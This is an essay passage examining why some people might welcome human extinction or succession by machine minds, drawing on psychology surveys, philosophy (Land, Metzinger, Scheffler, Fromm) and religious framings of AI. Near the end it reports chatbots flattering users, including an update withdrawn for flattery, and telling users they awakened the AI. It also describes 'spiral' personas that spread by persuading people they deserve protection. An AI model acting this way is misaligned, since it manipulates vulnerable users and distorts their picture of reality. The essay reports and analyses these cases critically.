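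Between 3% and 10% agreed strongly with nearly everything, including the disaster fantasy. These figures may be too high. Agreeing with any of the statements counts as wanting chaos, so someone who agrees with survey statements regardless of their content will look like a dangerous radical. The remaining 15% to 21% gave answers near the middle of the scale, and in the United States and Britain they tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously.

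Bertrams and Krispenz (2026) surveyed 817 people through an online panel for *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* and found that few agreed with the scale's seven statements. For each statement, at least half of the respondents chose the lowest possible score. The disaster fantasy averaged 1.6 out of 7. People with a greater need for chaos tended to be more misanthropic, but the correlation was only 0.29, so each trait accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

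Across eight American surveys with 10,921 participants, Petersen and colleagues found that the need for chaos had more to do with social status than with despair. It was highest among people who were willing to take big risks for status and who also felt lonely or near the bottom of society. Among people who did not feel lonely at all, willingness to take such risks was not linked to the need for chaos. Worry about losing one's own place in society also predicted it better than worry about the position of one's group. The researchers conclude that chaos-seekers want the respect they think society owes them, rather than a better society for everyone.

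People who seek chaos to gain respect need others to survive, because respect has to come from other people. Even when they fantasize about disaster, a small group survives, and they presumably expect to be in it. Machine rule would suit them badly, since everyone would rank below the machines. They might still cheer for an AI system that humiliated the people now at the top, but they would be cheering for the upheaval and could be bitterly disappointed by what followed.

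### Violence and a meaningless world

*Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?* (Snook, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies, with 2,245 participants in all, of people's general beliefs about the world and their intentions to commit violence for a cause. Many of the participants were activists, and some had already endorsed or committed such violence. Of the beliefs the researchers examined in four American ideological groups, only the belief that most things, including people, tend to matter was consistently related to violent intentions. People who held it were less willing to use violence.

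The researchers then compared prisoners in Kazakhstan and found that jihadist terrorists believed less strongly in a meaningful world than murderers, rapists and other violent offenders in the same prisons did. This helps rule out the possibility that violent people in general hold this belief weakly, although terrorists and other prisoners may differ in many ways.

Two experiments tested whether coming to see the world as more meaningful would reduce people's violent intentions. In one, Republicans who approved of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 did photography exercises for ten days that were designed to encourage this belief, and their violent intentions fell. In the other, the same exercises reduced violent intentions in a general American sample but didn't increase belief in a meaningful world. Something else about the exercises, such as spending time outdoors or paying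 attention to pleasant things, may therefore have caused the reduction.

Most violent extremists want a particular group or state to win, which is very different from wanting human extinction. A person who thought that nothing mattered would have no reason to prefer machines to humans. At most, the research suggests that such a person might put up less resistance to people who do prefer machines.

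### Suspense and endings

The literary critic Frank Kermode offered a gentler explanation of why people imagine the end of the world. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), he observed that everyone is born and dies in the middle of history, without seeing how it began or how it will turn out. People make sense of this position by telling stories with a beginning and an end. His smallest example is a clock, which repeats the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock", and the "tock" gives shape to otherwise empty time.

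This helps explain why believers often recalculate the date when a predicted end doesn't come, since having an ending matters more to them than when it happens. Kermode thought such stories harmless, and even necessary, as long as people remembered that they had made them up, but he warned that they become dangerous when people forget this and act on them.

An ending also relieves suspense. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2006) gave 32 volunteers electric shocks to the foot after varying delays. When the volunteers could choose, some preferred a stronger shock soon to a weaker one later. People who have spent years reading that AI might either save or destroy the world could similarly want the matter settled. But the shock was brief and the volunteers could feel relieved afterward, while human extinction would leave nobody to feel relief. Suspense can make people impatient for an outcome without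 making them want a bad one, and news that humanity was safe would relieve it just as well.

### Who thinks the end of the world would be good

The most thorough survey of beliefs about the end of the world is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. They then publicly registered their predictions and analysis plan and surveyed 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

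Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the new questionnaire measures five things:

- how soon people expect the end;
- whether they think humans will cause it;
- whether they think a divine or supernatural force will cause it;
- how much personal influence they feel they have over it;
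- whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad.

Nearly one in three Americans in the main study expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view the end more positively than other participants did, and to see it as a step towards something better. Nonreligious participants did not view it positively and thought it was further away.

The lead researcher, Matthew Billet, told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people understand the end of the world as extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Someone who expects God to restore the Earth for the righteous, for example, thinks of a good end as one that good people survive. These answers therefore don't show that a third of Americans expect human extinction, let alone that many of them want it.

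The researchers also asked each participant about one type of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants said how serious the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate and whether they would support extreme measures against it. These included martial law and, according to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem.

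People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action, perhaps because they thought nobody could or should prevent God's plan.

People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but they were also more willing to support extreme action against it. The researchers found this puzzling. Perhaps some people expect a better world after the end and believe they have a part to play in reaching it, so they prefer drastic action to waiting. Or some participants may simply have agreed with strong statements of every kind. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and because it only measured opinions, it cannot show that beliefs about the end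 caused any of the other answers.

Still, the result is a reason not to infer people's behaviour from their attitude to the end of the world. An engineer who speaks cheerfully about the end of the human era might also support strict safety rules. The survey also gives little reason to think that nonreligious people commonly look forward to the end of the world, so those who look forward to machine succession are probably unusual.

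### Freud's death drive

Discussions of apocalyptic wishes often mention Sigmund Freud's death drive, which seems to explain them. Freud proposed it in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920) because some behaviour did not fit his earlier theory that people seek pleasure and avoid pain. Soldiers back from the First World War kept dreaming about the events that had terrified them, and Freud's small grandson repeatedly threw away a toy as if to re-enact his mother's departures. Freud suggested that living things have an urge to return to an earlier state, and since lifeless matter came before life, he concluded that "the aim of all life is death". He later argued that people turn part of this drive outwards, as aggression.

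Freud himself called the idea speculation, and it has very little scientific support. Natural selection would work against a drive to die, because animals that followed it early in life would leave fewer offspring. Psychologists can explain the soldiers' nightmares as the persistence of frightening memories, without assuming any longing for death. The theory is also too flexible to test, because no behaviour would count against it. On Freud's account, a violent man has turned the drive outwards, a man who harms himself has turned it inwards, and a man who does neither has a drive towards life that is restraining it.

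Even people who take the death drive seriously do not agree that it would make anyone want humanity to end. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* interprets it as endless procrastination, in which people keep failing to reach a final point. On that reading, a prophecy that history is heading for extinction is almost the opposite of the death drive, because it gives history a goal.

### Nick Land's inhuman future

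The British philosopher Nick Land wants machines to replace humanity, for reasons that have little to do with pain or revenge. In the 1990s he taught at the University of Warwick, where he helped found a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. The philosopher Vincent Lê explains Land's thought in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*.

According to Lê, throughout his move from the revolutionary left to the anti-democratic right, Land has wanted to break people's habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around them. His main evidence that it doesn't is death, since everyone dies and no human belief or ideal will survive. In the late 1980s Land hoped that a revolt against capitalism would shake people out of their self-importance. By 1993 he thought capitalism itself would do this more thoroughly, by producing an artificial superintelligence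 that showed how limited human thought was.

Critics later named this philosophy accelerationism, and Lê distinguishes it from two movements that now use the word. White supremacist terrorists want to speed up social collapse so they can build a racially pure state. Many effective accelerationists in the technology industry expect machines to serve humans and make them rich. Land has no interest in preserving any human population, white or otherwise, and does not promise that anyone will benefit.

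Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, quotes Lê's account of the conclusion. In that account, Land's prediction that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" brings him joy because he is committed to knowing reality as it is, without human distortion, and humans can contribute to this only by getting out of the way.

Land is right that human ideals may not outlast the species, but it does not follow that the species should end. A woman who learns that her garden will be a car park in a hundred years has no reason to pave it today. People can also give up the idea that the universe revolves around them and carry on living, much as they did after learning that the Earth goes round the sun. The philosopher Ray Brassier, whom Lê discusses in an academic paper on Land, draws a similar lesson about human self-importance from the eventual destruction of the solar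 system, so nobody has to build a superintelligence to learn it.

Land's remaining reason is that he values knowledge. But curiosity is a human trait, and a universe indifferent to human ideals would be indifferent to knowledge too. Land prefers a future full of inhuman understanding to an empty one, so he keeps at least one human value even though he asks everyone else to give up theirs.

### Whether machine successors would fulfil these wishes

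Suppose that somebody sincerely has one of these wishes and can choose whether machines inherit the Earth.

| Wish | What would fulfil it | Would machine successors help? |
|---|---|---|
| To end suffering | Nobody is left who can suffer | Only if they cannot suffer themselves |
| To prevent human cruelty | Humans disappear or behave better | Only if they are less harmful than humans |
| To punish humanity | The guilty pay for what they did | They could carry out the punishment, but need not remain afterwards |
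| To tear down the social order | Survivors begin again in new positions | They might destroy the old order, but would probably dominate the new one |
| To end the suspense | Any definite outcome, including a good one | No more than other outcomes would |
| To remove the human point of view | Thought continues without humans | Yes, and they are essential |

Only Land's wish requires successors. The wish to end suffering is the hardest case, because replacing humans with machines that could suffer might make matters much worse. Suppose a company ran a million copies of a conscious AI system, and each copy suffered for one minute a day. Together they would go through almost two years of suffering every day. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has long argued that people should not even risk creating artificial consciousness, because it could multiply suffering in this way. *The problem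 of artificial suffering*, a summary of one of his later papers, describes the danger as an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a huge increase in unpleasant experience.

Pessimists and successionists who value machine experience would rank the possible futures differently. Daniel Faggella wants AI to carry consciousness further, whereas a pessimist wants consciousness to end. A world of unconscious machines would disappoint Faggella but might satisfy a pessimist, as long as no animals were suffering either. Derek Shiller's happy machines would have little appeal for Benatar, because he would count any pain against creating them and would consider even a painless machine no better off than if nobody had built it.

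There is one kind of machine that a pessimist could welcome wholeheartedly. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that surpasses humans even in ethics. It is kind, and it respects the values that people gave it. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they realise, because evolution has given them a talent for deceiving themselves.
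2. Relieving suffering is more urgent than adding to happiness, as most people already believe.
3. No one can suffer from not existing.
4. So it would be best for all future conscious beings on this planet if they never came into existence.

According to Metzinger, humans would reject this conclusion because of what he calls existence bias, a deep urge to keep living whether or not it is in their interest. The superintelligence would not have this bias and could easily end its own existence if it saw good reasons to. Metzinger speculates that it might already have freed itself from suffering. He expects that humans would immediately declare war on it.

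Such a machine could also deal with Hartmann's worry that misery would start again after humans had gone. It could stay behind to prevent suffering among wild animals and stop conscious life from evolving again, then switch itself off. Successionists would have nothing to celebrate in this outcome, because the machine would leave nothing of value behind.

Metzinger offers the story as a tool for thinking, not as a prediction, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He says anti-natalists would generally oppose killing anyone. He also admits that the claim about suffering might be false, or that technology could make it false. In a second scenario, the superintelligence helps people change their brains until they are free of the conflict that makes them suffer. Wild animals would still suffer, even if all humans were enlightened vegans.

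Lukas Gloor, a researcher who himself gives great weight to reducing suffering, thinks the story assumes too much. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he doubts that there is a single correct way to teach ethics to a machine. If its makers told it to infer people's values from their choices, it would observe that people nearly always choose to live, and it could never conclude that this was a bias. If the makers told it to work out what people would want after careful reflection, they would first have to decide what counted as careful reflection. The machine's verdict would depend on these decisions, so its great intelligence would not make the verdict authoritative.

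Gloor also objects that the story includes only pleasant and unpleasant experiences and leaves out people's goals. A mountaineer may endure frostbite and fear to reach a summit and be glad to have done it. Anyone who calls the climb bad because it hurt more than it pleased is overruling the climber about its purpose. A pessimist could reply that some suffering serves no purpose the sufferer would endorse, and that nobody asked them beforehand. This is true of a child dying in pain, and it is the best reason to take pessimism seriously.

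But it is also a reason to prefer Metzinger's second scenario. Gloor thinks people should aim for a future that has very little suffering, that as many people as possible can support, and that would not become a disaster if something went slightly wrong. Ending all births would almost certainly not win that support, but curing the causes of suffering might. A superintelligence that could design minds that did not suffer might well be able to help the minds that already exist.

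## How can the arrival of machine minds give a life meaning?

Some people welcome machine minds because they want something to continue, unlike most people who want humanity to end. A mathematician with no children and no belief in an afterlife may like to think that conscious machines will still be proving theorems in a million years, and that today's mathematicians helped them get started. Seeing a short life as an early part of a very long story can make it seem more important.

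### The wish to live on

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the American anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people cannot bear the thought of dying and leaving no trace, so they spend much of their lives trying to earn a place in something that lasts. He thought every culture has a "hero system", a set of roles that let people feel they matter, such as the soldier who dies for a country or the scholar who adds to human knowledge. Symbolic immortality is the resulting sense of living on through something that outlasts one's body.

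Machine minds could offer people symbolic immortality. Machines that repaired and copied themselves might last for billions of years, far longer than countries or families do. Anyone who had helped to build them, or whose writing they had learned from, could claim a tiny share in whatever they achieved. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit expects AI developers to be drawn to ideologies that present them as heroes for working on AI.

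The social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory in 1986. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, people could be crippled by terror at knowing they will die, and they manage this terror by maintaining shared beliefs about the world. If the theory is right, reminding people of death should make them defend those beliefs more strongly.

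In the standard experiment, some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. Others write about something else, often dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. In an experiment that Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994, American participants then judged two essay writers, one for the United States and one against it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the pro-American writer.

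The writing task does make people think about death. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with more than 3,400 participants. In one test, participants filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had just written about death formed more death-related words.

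It is much less clear that thinking about death makes people more patriotic. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes how 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to design. The rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, the average difference between people who wrote about death and the control group was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

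Defenders of the theory objected that the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, a time when one of the original researchers had said beforehand that they would not run the study. According to Chew and Yap (2021), a team led by one of the theory's originators also reanalysed the data, kept only the studies with at least 40 participants per condition, and found the effect. But Chew and Yap point out that the 1994 experiment had only 11 or 12 participants per condition, which makes it hard to blame small samples for the failure to find the effect. Other researchers analysed the same data many times, varying their starting assumptions and which laboratories they included. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most of these analyses counted against the effect.

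A single failed replication would matter less if the other experiments were sound. In *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) examined between 643 and 825 of them, depending on the analysis. They conclude that some reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many results may be spurious. They advise researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, meaning a reminder of death would account for roughly 3% of the variation in people's answers.

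Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) gives a harsher reading of the same data. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish successes and not failures, it estimates that about 11% of all the experiments, published or not, produced a statistically significant result. The margin of error extends down to 5%, the rate chance alone would produce if reminders of death had no effect, so the data cannot rule out that every published success was a fluke.

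Becker may still be right that people want to leave something lasting. Many people openly say they do, and a few minutes of writing about death is a poor test of a motive that might influence a whole career. But there is now little experimental evidence that a hidden terror of death produces this wish, so a critic should not assume that an engineer who looks forward to machine heirs is secretly terrified of dying.

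### Souls, legacies and machine heirs

Unlike a legacy, an immortal soul doesn't need an heir. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, therefore expected people who firmly believed in a soul to be less troubled by the end of humanity. In five studies, they gave participants an article predicting humanity's end and measured how far participants accepted the prediction.

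The first study found that believers in a soul resisted the article less than unbelievers did. Levesque (2016) describes the other studies in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*. In the second study, 81 participants also read an unrelated scientific article. Believers and unbelievers accepted that article about equally, so the believers were not simply more trusting of science.

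In the third study, some of the 80 participants first answered questions that made them think about symbolic immortality. This made believers in a soul less willing to accept that humanity would end. The fourth study, with 144 participants, compared the same questions with questions about death and dental pain. Only thoughts of symbolic immortality increased the believers' resistance. In the fifth, 74 participants read that the end was 50 to 200 years away. The researchers chose this period so that participants would not worry about their families, but 50 years is too short to rule out that worry, since many of their children would still be alive.

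Lifshin and colleagues conclude that belief in a soul protects people against the threat of humanity's end in a way that symbolic immortality does not. Their samples were small, and they worked in a research tradition whose other results have been hard to repeat. They also measured whether participants accepted a prediction that the world would end, which a person can do without being glad about it.

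If the finding is right, machine heirs could do for unbelievers what belief in a soul does for believers. An unbeliever who hopes to live on through scientific work has a reason to resist the thought of extinction, because nobody would be left to use the work. Machines that continued it would remove that reason. Researchers could test this by telling some unbelievers that humanity will die out and leave nothing behind, and others that it will die out but machines will preserve and extend human knowledge. If machine heirs have this effect, the second group should accept the prediction of extinction more readily.

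Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) did something similar with 360 atheists in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*. Some encountered the idea of an afterlife, and others the idea that medicine could extend life indefinitely. Reminders of death made the first group defend their secular beliefs more strongly, but had no such effect on the second. Atheists may find a comfort in technology that they don't find in religion. But indefinite life extension preserves the person, while machine heirs would preserve only what the person had contributed, so they are much more like a legacy than a soul. An uploaded mind would be closer to a soul, and in the Laakasuo surveys people who thought nothing survives death were somewhat more likely than others to approve of uploading.

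Many unbelievers may not need this comfort. Zarzeczna and Preston (2025), in *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*, asked 697 non-religious people in Britain and the United States to write about either death or dental pain. They then measured how much spiritual meaning, including awe and a sense of connection, the participants found in science. Writing about death made no detectable difference. Only 35% expressed existential anxiety in what they wrote, while 29% said they were not afraid of death. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data, which makes the null result more credible.

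### Projects that need a future

People can want the future to continue even if they don't fear death. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects most people would be deeply dismayed, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives.

Part of the dismay would be for loved ones who die in the disaster. But Scheffler thinks people would also lose interest in many of their own activities, especially projects that may not succeed for a long time and projects whose value lies in benefiting many people over many years. Cancer research fits both descriptions, and much work on reforming institutions or protecting the environment fits at least one. Scheffler is less sure that people would lose interest in art and scholarship, and expects interest in personal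 comfort and pleasure to decline least.

Scientists happily work on cures they do not expect to live to see, but the work would seem pointless if no one were going to outlive them. Scheffler concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own. People also like to feel at home in the future. If friends, or at least people who share their traditions, will still be there, the world after their death seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

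In a second thought experiment, everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. People now alive live out their lives but have no successors. Scheffler expects despair here too. Danaher observes that nobody's friends or children die early in this case, so the despair must be about the disappearance of people in general.

Philosophers have questioned both the psychology and the reasoning behind Scheffler's view. Harry Frankfurt replied that music, friendship and the relief of pain would keep their value even if the world were about to end. Susan Wolf pointed out that humanity will die out eventually, and that people who know this do not usually stop caring about their work. If they are right to keep caring, it is hard to see why an earlier end should make everything pointless. Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors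 with the money of later ones. If every generation's life gets its meaning from the next, humanity would have to continue forever.

These objections show that an approaching end would not make life worthless, but not that people would feel the same about cancer research as they do now. Scheffler admits that he is conjecturing about people's reactions, which may be less common than his argument suggests. In the extinction experiments by Schubert and colleagues, most participants who read the plain version of the story did not find the loss of humanity's future uniquely bad, though people may still depend on a future they seldom think about.

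### When only machines come after

Suppose now that humans die out peacefully and leave thinking machines behind. Some projects would recover their point and others would not.

| Project | If nobody comes after | If only machines come after |
|---|---|---|
| Curing cancer | Loses most of its point | Loses most of its point, because machines do not get cancer |
| Reforming the courts | Loses most of its point | Loses most of its point, unless the machines live under similar laws |
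| Proving a theorem | Uncertain | Keeps its point if the machines care about mathematics |
| Writing a novel | Uncertain | Depends on whether the machines can be moved by it |
| Protecting a forest | Loses most of its point | Keeps its point if the machines leave the forest standing |

*The middle column follows Scheffler's discussion; the last column extends it to machine successors.*

Whether a project still has a point depends largely on what the machines are like. Scheffler hopes for successors who share our values, and an AI system might share them if people built it well. A physicist who mainly wants someone to understand the universe could reasonably take comfort in machines that kept trying, but a nurse, whose work is caring for human bodies, has less to hope for from them.

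Danaher makes the best case for machine heirs. He thinks human DNA matters less than whether those who come after us think and care much as we do. Artificial offspring could meet that condition and also be sturdier than people, so the projects they inherited would be less likely to fail. His argument concerns the meaning such offspring would give to people's lives now, not the benefit to the offspring.

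Some philosophers and psychologists think that human values depend on having a human body that can be hungry, ill or tired. Danaher replies that robots could have bodies too, and that the love of knowledge and art has little to do with susceptibility to disease. The second point is plausible for mathematics but less so for literature, much of which is about illness, childbirth, ageing and death. A machine with no experience of these might understand few novels, even if it preserved all of them.

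He is less convincing about consciousness. He argues that nobody can prove that another person has experiences, so machines that behave like humans should cause no more worry than future humans. But people have good reason to think that others are conscious, because other people have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history as they do. That reason does not apply to a machine trained to imitate human behaviour.

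Danaher notes that Scheffler imagines a pill that would make people falsely believe humanity will continue. Most people would not feel that taking it preserved the value of their lives, because they want there to be a future, not just to believe in one. Machines that only seemed to care about our projects could offer the same false comfort.

Human successors usually need what earlier generations discovered, but even excellent machine heirs might not. Machines that surpassed humans might prove in an afternoon everything human mathematicians had proved in three thousand years. People could still take pride in having started the work, as parents do in a child who becomes a better musician than they are, but it would be hard to feel that a particular theorem had made much difference.

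In 2014, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this seemed increasingly probable. Sam Altman later used the same comparison in *The Merge*. It gives humanity a place in a larger story, but a bleak one, because a bootloader has nothing to do once the main system is running, and the system need not preserve anything of it. Musk was expressing a fear, although someone else could find the same idea inspiring.

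People find meaning in serving something greater when they care about its purpose, and being useful to it is not enough by itself. In *The Absurd* (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people learning that other creatures are raising them for food. They would then have a purpose in a larger scheme, but it would hardly console them. A scientist who loves knowledge may care what the machines discover, but someone indifferent to the machines' purposes gains no meaning from having helped to start them.

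### A technological heaven

Many critics think the hope for machine minds is religious. The historian David Noble made a similar case about technology in general in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that medieval Christian writers began to see practical crafts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this hope through Francis Bacon, a founder of modern scientific method, to twentieth-century work on space flight and AI, and complained that engineers who dream of transcendence neglect ordinary human needs.

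In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared writing about AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the righteous would live in glorified bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in popular books by Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their books, mortal bodies and slow brains make the present world unsatisfactory. Evolution takes the role of God, machine intelligence transforms the universe, and people upload their minds to join it.

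Some enthusiasts accept the comparison to religion. Guillaume Verdon has called effective accelerationism a "meta-religion". *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) quotes an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. As a teenager, he called its pursuit "the Interim Meaning of Life". He reasoned roughly that nobody yet knows what life is for, that a far more intelligent mind would be better at finding out, and that building one is therefore the most meaningful thing to do in the meantime.

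The hope that a machine will discover the meaning of life gives someone who has lost a religious faith, or never had one, a purpose that does not depend on answering the hardest questions first. But a machine that discovered the meaning of life might not act on it or share it with us. Yudkowsky found great meaning in this hope but gave it up after thinking about it further, because he came to believe that a superintelligence would probably pursue some goal of its own and kill everyone.

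The religious comparison also fits some of these hopes much better than others. Christians who believe in heaven expect to go there, and people who hope to upload their minds likewise expect to live in the future they imagine. But someone who welcomes complete replacement expects a paradise with no human beings in it. This attitude is closer to the devotion of a monk who asks for nothing in return than to a hope of salvation, and probably fewer people can feel it.

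### Does a religious form make a belief false?

Critics often treat the likeness to religion as a refutation. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and in predictions about superintelligence: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and concludes that policymakers should give less weight to warnings about AI, which are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

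A prediction's resemblance to scripture doesn't make it false. In 1801 Edward Jenner, the English doctor who developed vaccination, predicted that it would wipe out smallpox. His story resembles scripture too, with a suffering world, a prophecy, terrible epidemics, a rescue by people with special knowledge and a future free of the disease. The prediction came true, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. It was a good prediction because there was evidence that vaccination worked.

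The list of failed dates shows that people who announce the end of the world are usually wrong, but it doesn't settle whether predictions about AI are wrong too. A correct prediction of human extinction could never be added to the list, because nobody would be left to add it. Most of the failed predictions also came from religious traditions, while claims about AI concern machines that researchers can test. People who expect paradise from superintelligence and people who expect disaster both tell stories of this form, so the form doesn't help us choose between them.

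The comparison is still useful as a warning. When a prediction matches what people have long hoped for, they may accept it on weak evidence, and it is fair to ask what would change their minds. Someone who trusted superintelligence as others trust providence might also see no need to make it safe. Similarly, in the survey by Billet and colleagues, Americans who expected a divine end of the world were less willing to support extreme action against global risks.

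### Reverence for mathematics

Rudolf Laine gives a more sympathetic account of religious feeling among scientists and engineers. He calls this feeling neo-Pythagoreanism, after the ancient Greek followers of Pythagoras, who revered the mathematical order of the world. Laine is drawn to it himself and does not mean the name as an insult.

He describes a child with a gift for mathematics who finds most school subjects easy but takes special pleasure in this one. The child discovers a world that is purer and more orderly than everyday life. Entering it takes years of discipline, and what people learn there gives them the power to cure diseases and release the energy inside atoms. This world can also make people feel very small. Some respond with wonder, some become determined to master it, and others submit to it and begin to think that everything good must come from beyond messy human lives.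 To those who submit, a machine made of mathematics could seem a worthier inhabitant of the universe than a person.

Laine thinks the last step runs into Hume's objection, because mathematics describes how the world is, not how it ought to be. A more careful defender could say that the beauty of mathematics is evidence of its value. Laine replies that this defender should ask whether they really prefer mathematics to life or to children. He adds that the experience of beauty shows at most that a mind contemplating mathematics has value, not that mathematics would have value without minds to appreciate it.

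A defender could answer that machines might contemplate mathematics too, and might enjoy it more than humans can. That would make machine minds valuable if they were conscious, but it would not be a reason to remove human mathematicians. Laine's account is also based on personal experience and observation, not a survey. Plenty of mathematicians love their subject and want humanity to survive, so reverence for mathematics can be at most one influence among several. Researchers could compare mathematicians, engineers and people in other professions to see whether those who feel this reverence most strongly are more willing to accept machine successors.

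### Chatbots and shared awakenings

Some people have found a cosmic purpose in conversations with AI systems. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published accounts from people whose partners or relatives had developed spiritual beliefs while using ChatGPT. A woman in Idaho said her husband, a mechanic, first used it for problems at work and for translation. The chatbot later told him that his questions had brought it to life, gave itself a name and called him the "spark bearer". In June *The New York Times* reported on a mother of two who had asked ChatGPT to put her in touch with a higher plane. She came to believe that she was talking to non-physical beings and that one of them was her true partner.

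Conversations of this kind can develop gradually. A user asks whether the chatbot is conscious, and it gives an intriguing answer. The user responds warmly, and the chatbot continues in the same style, basing each reply on the conversation so far. Companies also train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Such conversations can also develop without a vulnerable user. When researchers at Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other, the conversations often drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and cosmic unity.

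Kulveit discusses chatbot characters called "spiral" personas, after a symbol they often use. They tend to promote grand theories of history and partnership between humans and AI. He argues that such personas spread when they persuade people that they are conscious and deserve protection, because those people then give them time and attention and publish what the personas write. This can happen even if the chatbot does not want it to.

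Nobody seems to have counted the people who believe in a shared awakening, and the available figures measure other things:

- In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The figure includes people who were already ill and people whose beliefs had nothing to do with AI.
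- Scott Alexander asked more than 4,000 of his readers in 2025 about cases among people they knew. He estimated that chatbots contributed to psychosis in somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people a year. His readers are not typical of the public, and they were judging other people's minds from outside.
- Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI system to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a serious potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Some of these involved a chatbot encouraging users to believe that they had a grand spiritual identity, but others concerned quite different matters, such as imagined persecution.

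These estimates suggest that such beliefs are rare among chatbot users but could still affect many people, because so many use chatbots. They do not show how many of those affected would welcome being surpassed. The mechanic's chatbot offered him a special role in its awakening, and a story like this gives meaning by making the user important. It may well lead someone to support rights for AI systems or to trust them with more power. It is less likely to make anyone content with a future without people, since the user would be gone too.

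## Why might handing over control come as a relief?

A person can also welcome machine rule while expecting to live under it. In the future that handoverists imagine, people keep their homes, families and pastimes, but well-meaning AI systems decide where society is going. Some people might be glad of this because deciding is hard work. They would no longer have to choose between candidates they dislike, or blame themselves when a choice turned out badly.

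Feeling relieved to give up a burden is different from believing that machines would govern better. A tired driver may be glad to let a friend take the wheel even if the friend drives badly, and may prefer to keep driving when not tired, even if the friend drives well. Psychologists have mostly studied the relief, whereas the best-known arguments for handing over control depend on the belief that machines would govern better.

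### Fromm's *Escape from Freedom*

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm left Germany after the Nazis came to power. In *Escape from Freedom* (1941), he tried to explain why millions of Germans had given up their liberty so readily. He distinguished between "freedom from" outside constraints and "freedom to" develop one's abilities and form ties with other people. He argued that modern Europeans had thrown off many constraints without learning what to do next.

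A medieval craftsman could rarely change his trade, town or rank, but he knew where he belonged. Capitalism and the Protestant Reformation loosened these bonds. A merchant could now grow rich or go bankrupt by his own efforts, and a Protestant faced God without the Church as a go-between. Fromm thought this independence left many people feeling alone and insignificant. Some overcame the feeling through love and satisfying work, while others tried to get rid of their freedom in one of three ways:

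- **Authoritarianism.** They attach themselves to something stronger by submitting to it, or they dominate weaker people, and often they do both. Some rely on what Fromm calls a "magic helper", a person, god or principle that they expect to protect them and take responsibility for their lives.
- **Destructiveness.** They try to destroy the world that makes them feel powerless.
- **Automaton conformity.** They adopt the opinions and wishes of the people around them, mistake these for their own, and so stop feeling different and alone.

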